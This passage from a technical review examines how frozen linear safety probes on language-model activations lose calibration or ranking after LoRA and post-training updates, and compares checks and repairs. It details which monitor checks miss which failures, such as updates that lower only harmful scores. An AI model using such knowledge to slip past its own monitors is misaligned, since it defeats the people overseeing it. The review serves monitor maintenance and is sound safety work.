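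Even a small cosine can raise the false-positive rate because the prompts move so far. The training prompts have a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 4,096 coordinates, so a typical prompt lies about √4,096 = 64 from their average. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average benign prompt had moved 51, about 80% as far. Only 2.09 of this was along w. If benign scores had a standard deviation of 2 on this scale, that would still raise the false-positive rate from 1% to about 10%.

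Shire and Kim had also predicted that safety training would align the movement more closely with the probe even when the movements were about equally long. They could not confirm this, because at each number of steps the safety adapters' movements were both longer and better aligned. Comparing runs with different numbers of steps partly avoids this problem. The movement after 100 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF was shorter than after 25 steps on Alpaca (22.3 against 28.9) but changed the average benign score far more, so length alone can't explain the difference in effect.

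The same measurements may explain why damage was greatest after 25 steps. Between 25 and 100 steps, the safety adapters' movements shrank by more than half, while the cosines fell by less than a fifth, so the adapters still pushed benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side, but less far. This may be because early training makes a crude change to all the activations, which later steps refine. That is a guess, and a second seed might not show the same pattern.

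The increase in harmful prompts flagged closely tracks the movement along w, even though Shire and Kim measured that movement only on benign prompts. This suggests that the adapters shifted the activations of benign and harmful prompts in the same direction by similar amounts. Such a shift would miscalibrate the threshold but mostly preserve the ranking, as the small AUC changes indicate.

### Supervised, preference and reinforcement stages

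Developers often turn a base model into a chat model by supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. In Shire and Kim's tests on OLMo-2, the supervised stage multiplied the probe's false-positive rate by 5.87, while the preference and reinforcement stages multiplied it by only 1.05 and 1.06. Each factor comes from a new probe trained on the checkpoint just before that stage, so the tests don't follow a single probe through all three.

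The switch to a chat template at the supervised stage can't explain all of the 5.87, because the false-positive rate also tripled from the base OLMo-2 to the final chat model when both received raw text. But the result depends on how the probe takes its input. For a last-token probe, the supervised stage roughly halved the false-positive rate.

Later stages aren't always harmless either. At a target false-positive rate of 5%, preference training of Tülu 3 cut the actual rate by 37%. When the probe used the last token, preference training of OLMo-2 more than tripled the share of XSTest's safe prompts that were flagged, but raised the false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts by only 15%.

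*Fighting the drift*, the anonymous study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, also finds that most of the damage occurs at the supervised stage. The agreement is useful because the study uses the same probes through all three stages, so damage can accumulate.

Directions learned separately at each stage show a similar break, with most of the change coming between the base model and the supervised checkpoint. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model recognizes that someone is testing it, at several stages of Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The directions from the supervised, preference and final checkpoints had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, or angles under 4°. The base model's direction had a cosine with them of only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger, or angles of 44° and 34°. Tsatsos's results showed that angles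 of this size needn't ruin a frozen probe.

Refit probes also gain most at the first stage. On Ravulapalli and Chadha's recall task, OLMo-2's own errors fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 49 and 48 after later stages, and refit probes levelled off at the same point. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that truth probes trained on each post-trained OLMo-3 checkpoint had lower error than those trained on the base model, whatever the number of labels. A developer who keeps a base-model probe may therefore miss an improvement even if the probe stays as accurate as before.

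For reinforcement learning, the smallest change in activations comes from Tsatsos's preliminary run, which trained the base model without a supervised stage first. Activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, and the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts also barely changed, with a cosine of at least 0.999. Changes this small hardly test whether a probe survives fine-tuning, and Tsatsos warns against generalizing from these checkpoints to reinforcement learning as a whole.

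Supervised fine-tuning nearly always comes first, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of its place in the sequence. The first stage might do the most damage whatever its method, because the base model has the most left to learn about acting as an assistant. Probes on finished chat models aren't necessarily stable, though, since Duan's adapters damaged many of them. Applying preference training directly to a base model, or a second round of supervised training to a finished chat model, would help separate the two explanations.

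### LoRA settings still to test

Shire and Kim varied only the dataset and the number of steps across their nine runs, keeping the rank, the scaling constant α, the learning rate and the choice of adapted matrices fixed. Duan also used rank 16 and mostly one update strength for each type of fine-tuning. Neither study shows whether an adapter that changes the model less would avoid degrading the probe's performance.

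A lower rank is unlikely to protect a probe by itself. In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim trained rank-1 adapters to move a probe's benign scores by up to two standard deviations, and in at least 80% of cases the movement was within a factor of 1.5 of the intended size. Ordinary training doesn't aim to move the scores, so a low rank might still reduce accidental damage.

The learning rate seems a better candidate, because the movement was largest so early in training. Repeating the 25-step runs on Alpaca and PKU-SafeRLHF with several seeds and two or three learning rates would show whether the early peak is real and whether lower learning rates avoid it. Each run would need only about 400 examples. The choice of matrices needs a separate comparison, with adapters on attention alone, on the feed-forward part alone and on both. That comparison should also include chat models, because Shire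 and Kim's series used only a base model, and companies often add adapters to instruction-tuned models.

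## How can a stale probe be found and repaired?

A developer can find most stale probes without new labels by running stored prompts through the updated model and comparing the frozen probe's new scores with its old ones. If a stale probe still ranks prompts well, it only needs a new threshold. If its AUC has dropped, it needs to be realigned or refitted and then given a new threshold.

### Predicting which probes will go stale

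Duan built a predictor that estimates how much AUC a probe will lose before anyone evaluates the updated model. It uses only facts available in advance:

- what the probe monitors, at which layer of which model, and what kind of update is coming
- how well the probe works on the original model, including its AUC and its recall at strict false-positive rates
- how the original activations look to the probe, for example how far apart the two groups' averages are and how large the probe's weights are

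A lookup table can capture much of the pattern in the benchmark, for example by listing how much privacy probes at layer 8 lose on average after a safety adapter. Duan therefore compared the learned predictors with eight such tables. Each test left out one whole group of cells, trained on the rest, and ranked the omitted cells by expected loss. The figures below are rank correlations between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

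| Group left out | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One type of update | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |
| One monitored property | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |

Duan had decided beforehand that a gain of 0.05 in at least two tests would count as success, and three tests reached that gain. The predictor failed on an unseen model, which matters most to a developer whose model isn't in the benchmark. With only two models, the predictor had just one to learn from.

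The gains on unseen updates may also be too high. When Duan left out the LoRA cells, the merged LoRA cells, which have almost identical losses, stayed in the training data. Unlike a table indexed by the update's name, a learned predictor can use the adapter's purpose to connect the two. Leaving out each adapter together with its merged copy would be a fairer test. The gain of 0.053 on unseen properties is fragile because Duan compared the best of 16 combinations of learning method and feature set with the best of eight tables, which gives the learned predictors more chances of a lucky score.

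The predictor can still save work when a developer has time to check only some of the cells. Checking the 30% with the highest predicted risk finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than checking 30% chosen with a lookup table or at random, Duan's two comparison methods.

The predictor can't show that a probe is safe to leave alone. Its root-mean-square error is 0.038 AUC, which is large compared with the 0.05 drop that counts as big. If the errors were normally distributed, a probe with a predicted loss of 0.02 would still have about a one in five chance of a big drop. The predictor also uses no information about the trained adapter, so it makes the same prediction for two adapters made with the same recipe, even though they can do different amounts of damage. Duan recommends using it to decide what to check first, not as a replacement for checking.

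### Re-scoring stored benign prompts

Shire and Kim propose a check for after the update. The developer keeps the benign prompts that originally set the threshold, runs them through the updated model, and computes the mean and standard deviation of the frozen probe's scores. The check then estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

T is the frozen threshold, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores, with subscript 0 for before the update and 1 for after. Each bracket is the share of a normal curve that lies above the threshold. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

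For example, suppose benign scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.326, which flags 1% of them. After an update, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.1. The threshold is now (2.326 − 0.5)/1.1 = 1.66 standard deviations above the mean, so it flags 4.8% of benign scores if they are still normally distributed. G is therefore 4.8, and the check raises an alarm.

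The check takes its means and spreads only from the stored prompts, unlike the two-moment model. Shire and Kim evaluated the check on other benign prompts.

They tested the check on 156 combinations of update and layer from their first phase, using the same damage cutoffs of 2 and 0.5. About 103 were damaged. The table compares the check with four alternatives.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
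|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate (G) | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Counting stored benign prompts above T | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on benign scores | 0.966 | 0.543 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.479 | above 0.898 |
| Duan's AUC criteria | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The AUC criteria found two of the damaged cases and missed the rest, because most of these updates moved the scores without changing their order. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is sensitive to any difference between two distributions, so it also flagged many harmless changes. Average thresholded confidence, a published method for estimating a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data, missed about half of the damage at the cutoff Shire and Kim used.

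Simple counting did about as well as the formula and doesn't assume a normal curve, so it suits a developer with thousands of stored prompts. The formula is more useful with few prompts. With 200, a 1% threshold leaves only two prompts above it, and one more or less changes the count by half. Shire and Kim found that the formula separated damaged from undamaged cases better than counting with 200 prompts.

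An alarm's reliability depends on how common damage is. Two thirds of these cases were damaged, so nearly all alarms were correct. If only one update in ten did damage, half of the alarms would be false at the same error rates, but only about 1% of the cleared probes would have a damaged threshold. A false alarm does little harm here, since the developer only has to look more closely.

The check's accuracy varied across models. It flagged only about a third of the few layers damaged by Qwen2.5-7B's instruction tuning, and it wrongly flagged two of the three undamaged layers between the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. It did better overall on Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs, where it flagged 95.9% of the damaged layers and cleared 98.8% of the undamaged ones, while the AUC criteria flagged only 4.3% of the damaged layers. However, when Shire and Kim removed the test prompts that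 also appeared in the HH-harmless training data, the share of undamaged layers the check cleared in the six safety runs fell from 98.7% to 78.4%, a drop they couldn't explain.

### Why benign prompts aren't enough

A check on benign scores can't detect an update that lowers only the scores of harmful prompts. Suppose the harmful prompts in the example above had a mean score of 2.326, so the probe flagged half of them and had an AUC of 0.95. If an update lowers that mean by 1 without changing benign scores, the false-positive rate stays at 1% and G stays at 1, but the probe flags only 16% of harmful prompts and its AUC falls to 0.83.

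Duan's criteria would catch this case immediately. The two kinds of check detect different failures, so a developer should run both. AUC and the detection rate require labelled harmful prompts, but stored ones are often enough. Nobody has reported how the benign-score check performs on the adapters in Duan's benchmark, where loss of ranking is the main problem.

Comparing activations directly is a poor substitute for either. Shire and Kim tried linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models position the same prompts relative to one another. A value of 1 means the arrangements match. Between the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate tripled. Mistral-7B's instruction tuning caused the largest rise in false positives, but its lowest CKA at any layer was still 0.918.

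This is because CKA subtracts each model's average activation before comparing the models, and it ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale. A shift shared by all prompts can therefore ruin a probe's threshold, and a rotation can ruin its ranking, without changing CKA.

### Re-setting the threshold

The repair that takes the least work is to replace only the threshold T and keep the rest of the probe. The developer runs the stored benign prompts through the updated model and sets T so that the probe flags at most 1% of them. With 1,000 prompts, this takes one short pass through the model and a sort of the scores. The developer needs the prompts themselves, because their old scores don't show how the probe will score them on the updated model.

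In all nine of Shire and Kim's first-phase tests, this returned the average false-positive rate to 0.98–1.02 times its target with stored prompts and 0.96–1.02 times with fresh ones. It also brought the false-positive rate of their neural-network probe to between half and twice its target in all nine. The averages do not show the usual sampling error of a strict threshold, which falls from about 0.3 percentage points with 1,000 prompts to 0.14 with 5,000.

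The detection rate doesn't necessarily return to its old value. In seven of the nine tests, it stayed close to the earlier rate or rose above it. After Mistral-7B's instruction tuning, it ended lower on Aegis 2.0 and also on WildGuardMix, where it fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. If the update has weakened the ranking, the probe will miss more harmful prompts or raise more false alarms. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that after LoRA fine-tunes, re-setting the threshold on benign prompts gave a frozen probe accuracies from 0.45 to 0.97.

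The benign prompts also have to resemble those the developer used to validate the old threshold. According to Shire and Kim, the anonymous study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B found that prompts from another population left the false-positive rate off target. Developers also need to protect stored reference prompts from tampering, since the new threshold depends entirely on them.

A developer without benign prompts might use ordinary traffic to reset the threshold instead. If the old threshold flagged the top 1.4% of traffic, the developer can set the new one to flag the top 1.4% again. Shire and Kim found that this works well as long as the share of harmful prompts stays the same, with false-positive rates of 0.98 to 1.09 times the target.

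Resetting the threshold to keep the same alarm rate fails when the share of harmful prompts changes. In 1,000 prompts with 10 harmful ones, the probe might flag 14, of which 4 are harmful. If 50 in every 1,000 prompts are later harmful, the new threshold still allows only 14 alarms, most of them for harmful prompts. The false-positive rate looks excellent, but the probe misses at least 36 of the 50. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share from 1% to 5%, the detection rate fell to between 20% and 32%. They also cite a result from *Rankings survive, scales drift* that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be right for every update.

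### Re-standardising the activations

The next repair recomputes each coordinate's mean and standard deviation on the updated model and keeps the probe's weights, offset and threshold. This undoes shifts and stretches in individual coordinates. Subtracting a new mean changes every prompt's score by the same amount, so this step can't improve AUC. Dividing by new standard deviations changes the relative weight of the coordinates and could improve AUC a little.

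Whether this repair works depends on the prompts used to recompute the statistics. Shire and Kim trained their probes on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. When they recomputed the statistics on those training prompts, the false-positive rate returned to 1.01–1.71 times its target. When they used 1,000 prompts of which 1% were harmful, the rate rose to between 4.7 and 24 times the target, which was worse than no repair in eight of the nine tests. Using only benign prompts also pushed the rate above the target in the same way.

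The overshoot occurs because the training set is half harmful, while the new means are computed on benign prompts alone. Suppose benign prompts score −1.16 on average and harmful ones +1.16, each group has a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1.16, which flags 1% of benign prompts. The average score on the training set is then 0. Recomputing the means on benign prompts alone moves the benign average from −1.16 to 0, although the model hasn't changed. The threshold is now only 1.16 standard deviations above the benign average, so the probe flags about 12% of benign prompts.

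The repair therefore needs the original training prompts, or a new set with the same balance. Even then it is less accurate than a new threshold, so there is little reason to use it on a linear probe that still ranks prompts well. It may help more under compression. Shire and Kim report that *Frozen input-harm probes under compression* re-centred a probe on the compressed model's average activations and removed most of the fall in detection at the layers the paper focused on.

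### Realigning the activations

Realignment tries to undo more complicated changes by translating the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models. For prompt i, this gives an old activation hᵢ and a new one h′ᵢ. A ridge map then consists of the matrix A and offset c that minimise

Σ ‖hᵢ − (Ah′ᵢ + c)‖² + λ‖A‖²

The first part measures how far the translated activations are from the old ones, and the second penalises large entries in A. A Procrustes map drops the penalty and requires A to be a rotation or reflection, so it can't stretch or squeeze the activations. With either map, the frozen probe takes Ah′ + c as its input.

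For a linear probe, realignment in effect finds new weights without labels. The developer can combine the map with the probe's weights once and get another linear probe that works directly on the new activations, so realignment adds almost no computation when the probe runs.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, using prompts set aside for fitting the map. Of these, 105 weren't stale enough to need repair, and it repaired the other 111, 51 of which were for privacy. Two controls, a random rotation and a map fitted on mismatched prompts, made the probes much worse, so the improvement depended on matching each prompt with itself.

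Duan counts a repair as successful if it recovers at least half of the lost AUC or brings AUC above 0.70. This rule is lenient, since a probe that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and recovers to 0.90 would pass while still 0.05 below where it started. Typical results were much better than the rule requires. Privacy probes returned to an AUC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. These are Duan's best label-free results for each update, and a developer without labels might not know which variant was best.

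Dingeto's linear map worked equally well in all nine cases with much smaller models. *Fighting the drift*, the anonymous study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, reports less encouraging results. According to Shire and Kim's summary, realignment closed much of the gap between the stale probe and a refit one, but it sometimes fell short of refitting or made the probe worse.

### Why the two realignment results differ

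Shire and Kim applied ridge and Procrustes maps to nine first-phase tests, nine second-phase tests and their nine LoRA runs. The table shows their results with maps fitted on the stored benign prompts, next to Duan's results.

| | Duan | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Probes before repair | 111 of 216 stale | none stale by AUC |
| Map | fitting method not stated | ridge and Procrustes |
| What the repair had to restore | AUC | AUC, and the false-positive rate at the old threshold |
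| AUC after repair | all 111 passed | all passed |
| False-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 | not reported | 27 of 27 with ridge, 13 of 27 with Procrustes |

These results are compatible because a map can put the prompts back in the right order and still change the scale of their scores. Suppose it pulls every score 20% closer to the benign average. In the example with an AUC of 0.95, the false-positive rate then falls from 1% to 0.18% and the detection rate from 50% to 28%. The AUC stays the same because the order of the prompts doesn't change.

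Duan also concludes that no stale probe needed score calibration, which the repair experiment kept as a fallback. But calibration that only shifts or rescales the scores doesn't change AUC, so a test based on AUC could not have shown that such calibration was needed. Duan's result therefore doesn't mean that the old threshold still worked.

The ridge map probably shrinks scores much as the example describes. Shire and Kim fitted it on 1,000 benign prompts, while activations in most of their models have between 3,584 and 4,096 coordinates. Those prompts can cover at most 999 directions around their average, and a ridge map sets any part of a new activation outside those directions to zero. Their Procrustes map, which changes activations as little as possible, doesn't have this problem. The evidence for shrinkage is mixed, though. In an earlier run, Shire and Kim correctly predicted that Procrustes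 would restore the false-positive rate better than ridge, but they were wrong about how much each map would narrow the spread of scores.

The ranking of the two maps also changed with the set-up. With maps fitted on a larger set of harmful and benign prompts, Procrustes did better on only two of seven model pairs when averaged over all layers. With scikit-learn's weaker default weight penalty on the probe, it did better on six. Dingeto's finding that rotation alone wasn't enough counts against Procrustes. A developer should probably try both maps, keep the one that does better on held-out labelled prompts, and then set a new threshold. The threshold should be set on prompts that weren't used to fit the map, because the map will match the prompts it was fitted on unusually well.

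### Refitting with labels

Refitting is the most thorough repair for lost AUC, with a median recovery of 0.981 in Duan's cells. It helps little when the probe still ranks examples well. Across 16 of Shire and Kim's comparisons, including six LoRA runs, refitting raised AUC by a median of only 0.0020. A refit probe has new weights, so it always needs a new threshold.

Labels may be less of an obstacle to refitting a probe than the usual order of repairs suggests. If the labels describe the prompt, as all of Duan's do, a developer who still has the training prompts can refit the probe on them without any new labelling. Refitting requires only the updated model, while realignment also requires the old model or its stored activations. Both refitted and realigned probes need validation.

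Realignment makes more sense than refitting when the labels describe the model's own conduct and have gone out of date, or when the developer had to delete the labelled data, as might happen with personal information. It can also use any number of unlabelled prompts. Duan recommends trying it first and refitting only the probes that remain stale, which is reasonable if labels are scarce. Anchored probes, which use angles to stored example prompts, lose less AUC after an update, but a developer would have to adopt them beforehand.

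### A sequence of checks after a LoRA update

Suppose a company is about to add a LoRA adapter to a chat model with two frozen probes, one for harmful requests and one for personal data. Each probe has a 1% threshold. For each one, the company has kept the original training set, 5,000 benign prompts and 1,000 labelled positive prompts. The results below are invented.

1. **Count false alarms.** The company runs the benign prompts through the adapted model before any customer uses it. The harmfulness probe used to flag 50 of its 5,000 and now flags 240. The privacy probe goes from 50 to 65, which is too small a change to raise an alarm.

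2. **Measure ranking and detection.** It then scores the labelled positives. The harmfulness probe's AUC has barely moved, from 0.950 to 0.946. The privacy probe's has fallen from 0.85 to 0.74, a loss that the count of false alarms gave no hint of.

3. **Re-set the threshold where the ranking is intact.** For the harmfulness probe, the company sets a new threshold on half of the benign prompts and tests it on the other half, where it flags 28 of 2,500, or 1.1%. That is within sampling error of the target. The probe now detects 47% of harmful prompts, down from 50%. If the company can't accept that, it can refit this probe as well.

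4. **Refit or realign where the ranking is damaged.** The labels for personal data are still correct, so the company refits the privacy probe on its original training prompts, and AUC returns to 0.84. Without those labels, it would have run fresh unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a realignment map. In both cases it then sets a new threshold on benign prompts that played no part in the repair.

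5. **Test on prompts that no earlier step used.** These should include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as XSTest's safe ones. The company also looks at each category of harmful request separately, since a good average can hide a loss in one of them.

6. **Save the new baseline.** The company stores the prompts, the new scores and the new thresholds with the adapter's version number, so that it can compare the next update with this one.

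With two probes, the company can check both. If it served fifty adapters with several probes each, it could use Duan's predictor, or a table of past losses by property and adapter type, to decide which probes to check first. It would still run the first two steps on each probe before relying on it.
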